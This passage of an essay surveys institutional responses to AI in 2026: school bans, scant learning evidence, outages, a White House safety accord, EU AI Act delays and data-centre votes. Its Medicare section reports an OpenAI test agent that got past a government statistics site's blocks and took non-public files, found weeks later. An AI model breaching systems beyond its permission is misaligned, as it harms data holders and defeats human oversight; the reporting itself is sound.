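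Neither district fully controls whether students meet AI. The Los Angeles ban covers only the district's own devices, so students can still use their phones. Google Search also shows AI summaries by default, and the district told students not to interact with them (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*), but a child can't easily forget an answer after reading it. In November, Google said that districts that ban AI would not be able to use Google Search at all (Meltzer, *AI tools might help teachers. Students?*). A school may therefore spend months writing its rules and then have to rewrite them because a supplier has changed its product.

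### What schools had to go on

The districts had very little good evidence to help them decide. A Stanford University database has 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52, about 3 per cent, tested whether AI caused students to do better or worse. Only ten of those studies were done in American schools, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026).

The Stanford researchers found that students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. In one study of an American mathematics website, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems written in words, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. Their results on those problems in supervised tests then fell relative to the graph problems, according to EdexLive's *Stanford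 University review questions AI's role in student learning* (2026). This is good evidence that some students had let a chatbot do practice they needed, though the website's data didn't show whether they had used one.

The evidence is growing fast. The previous edition of the review, in March, covered 20 studies. But a study that follows a class for a whole school year still takes more than a year to produce results. If it starts in September 2026, ends in June and takes another six months to analyse and publish, it will appear around the end of 2027. Both districts have to decide what replaces their bans well before then, and by the time the study is published, students will be using newer models than the ones it tested.

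Susanna Loeb, one of the Stanford authors, advises districts to go without AI if they don't want to plan carefully for it. On that advice the bans are reasonable, since they give officials a year to plan, but a year probably isn't long enough to find out what works.

### The Medicare break-in

The Australian government had much less control over its first encounter with a rogue AI agent. As part of a test, OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, so it turned to the statistics website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it got past the site's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

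The Australian public found out on 24 September, 98 days after the break-in, counting by US dates. Nobody, including OpenAI, noticed the break-in for up to 55 of those days. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It then waited at least 29 more days before telling the Australian government, and said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

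The government took the remaining 14 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which often received hoaxes and was checked by staff once a day. The email sat in the inbox for almost 36 hours, and then the weekend came. Staff confirmed the weakness on the fifth day, and the news reached the prime minister's office on the ninth.

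The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The site held statistics about groups of patients, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's records. The delay is more worrying than the damage, because a warning about a more serious break-in would presumably have gone to the same inbox.

After an OpenAI agent's Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce, started moving the data to a better-protected website and planned an AI safety law for 2027. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who studies catastrophic risks, says governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against hacking. That would at least save the time needed to pass new ones.

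### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several other large organisations. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across America for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, said the failures had made people realise "how many parts of their lives they've handed over" to systems they don't understand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

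Many people suspected AI, but officials said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that hackers had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure, and the aviation agency blamed overloaded old equipment. Rohit Krishnan, an AI researcher, calculated that this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026). Outages were at least as bad in 2013, long before ChatGPT, so a bad run doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible.

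One outage did have an indirect link to AI. After AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, security experts urged everyone in October to install fixes quickly. When an internal network at the National Security Agency failed on 17 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said systems had not restarted properly after these fixes, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*.

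Installing a security repair quickly can be a sensible decision even if it breaks an organisation's own systems. Suppose a firm can install a repair today, with a 5 per cent chance of causing an outage, or test it for ten days and reduce that chance to 1 per cent. An outage would cost £100,000, so testing saves £4,000 on average. A break-in would cost £1 million, so installing the repair today is the better choice if waiting ten days would raise the chance of a break-in by more than 0.4 percentage points.

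| Daily chance of a break-in | Average cost of waiting ten days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | £1,000 | Test the repair first |
| 1 in 1,000 | £10,000 | Install it at once |

If AI makes it ten times easier for attackers to use the flaw, the firm should therefore skip the testing. Its repairs will then cause five times as many outages, even if nobody attacks it. Staged release would help by keeping the first row true for longer.

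### Promises in Washington and delays in Brussels

The American government mostly asked AI companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

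The Accord followed disclosures about models getting into systems they should not have entered, and it explicitly covers this danger. The companies agreed to have their internal teams and auditors in place by 31 December and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Three months is quick for hiring an auditor and setting up a new team, but Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model in November, before the first deadline. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also sets no common method of testing, so auditors could hold each of six companies to a different standard.

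On the day he signed the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Another order that day put an AI chatbot on America.gov to help people find government services, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Agencies may therefore have to call a chatbot like this one "super intelligence". If superintelligence in the researchers' sense arrived, American officials would already be using the obvious name for it to describe ordinary software.

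The European Union wrote binding rules and then postponed many of them. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, and the duties for that software would otherwise have begun on 2 August, six days after the amendment took effect. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so job applicants will have waited more than six and a half years for this protection.

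The same amendment banned apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and that ban began to apply only about four months later, on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). A regulator can describe such an app in a sentence and forbid it, whereas a firm with hiring software has to learn what counts as a fair system and then show that it has one.

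### Votes on data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten American states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballots, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

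People could have cast these votes without any opinion about AGI. They had time to object because a data centre needs land, permits and a lot of electricity before it can run. The developer still needs something from the town, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that stop needing people. But a town controls only its own land. If the company builds elsewhere, the residents avoid the noise and the bills, while the software still reaches their offices and schools on the same day as everyone else's.

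### What was quick and what was slow

The cases differ greatly in how much warning people had and in what finally made them act.

| Institution | Warning | What it noticed first | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's schools | Almost four years of chatbots | Parents' anger at its draft rules | About half a year from the draft to the ban |
| Australia's Medicare agency | None before the break-in | An email from OpenAI | 5 days to confirm the weakness |
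| National Security Agency | The PHP alert in October | The alert | Repairs within weeks, then an outage |
| White House | Months of reports about rogue agents | The same reports | About three months from the Accord to its first deadline |
| European Union | Years, as it proposed its rules before ChatGPT | Risks it could list in advance | Over six and a half years for hiring software |
| Local voters | Public plans for data centres | Bills, water and air | One election |

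Institutions acted fastest when they only had to ban or reject something. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks, the EU banned the nudification apps within months, and towns rejected data centres in a day. Institutions took much longer to work out what should happen instead, because that required evidence, common standards or people who knew how to check a model. Quick bans can also be short-lived, as the New York schools' first one was.

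Advance warning helped less than might be expected. Schools had years of warning but little evidence about what to do. The European Union started writing rules early, but most firms don't have to follow them yet. The Medicare agency had no warning, and most of the delay there was outside its control.

These few cases can't show how institutions in general cope. They made the news because something had gone wrong or people were angry, so a tax office that adapted quietly would not be among them. But they suggest that a tenfold acceleration would leave institutions very little time to adapt. New York took 45 months after ChatGPT's launch to arrive at its present rules. At ten times the speed, the AI progress of those 45 months would take four and a half months, less than half a school year.

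MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to make some decisions ahead of time, because they worry that if each advance in AI is modest, people will never agree that something serious is happening. They propose choosing a "trigger point", such as the moment when AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. A government could then debate its emergency measures while there is still time and have them ready.

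This can work only if someone outside the laboratories can tell when AI has reached the trigger point. But the laboratories don't yet have to publish how much of their research AI does.
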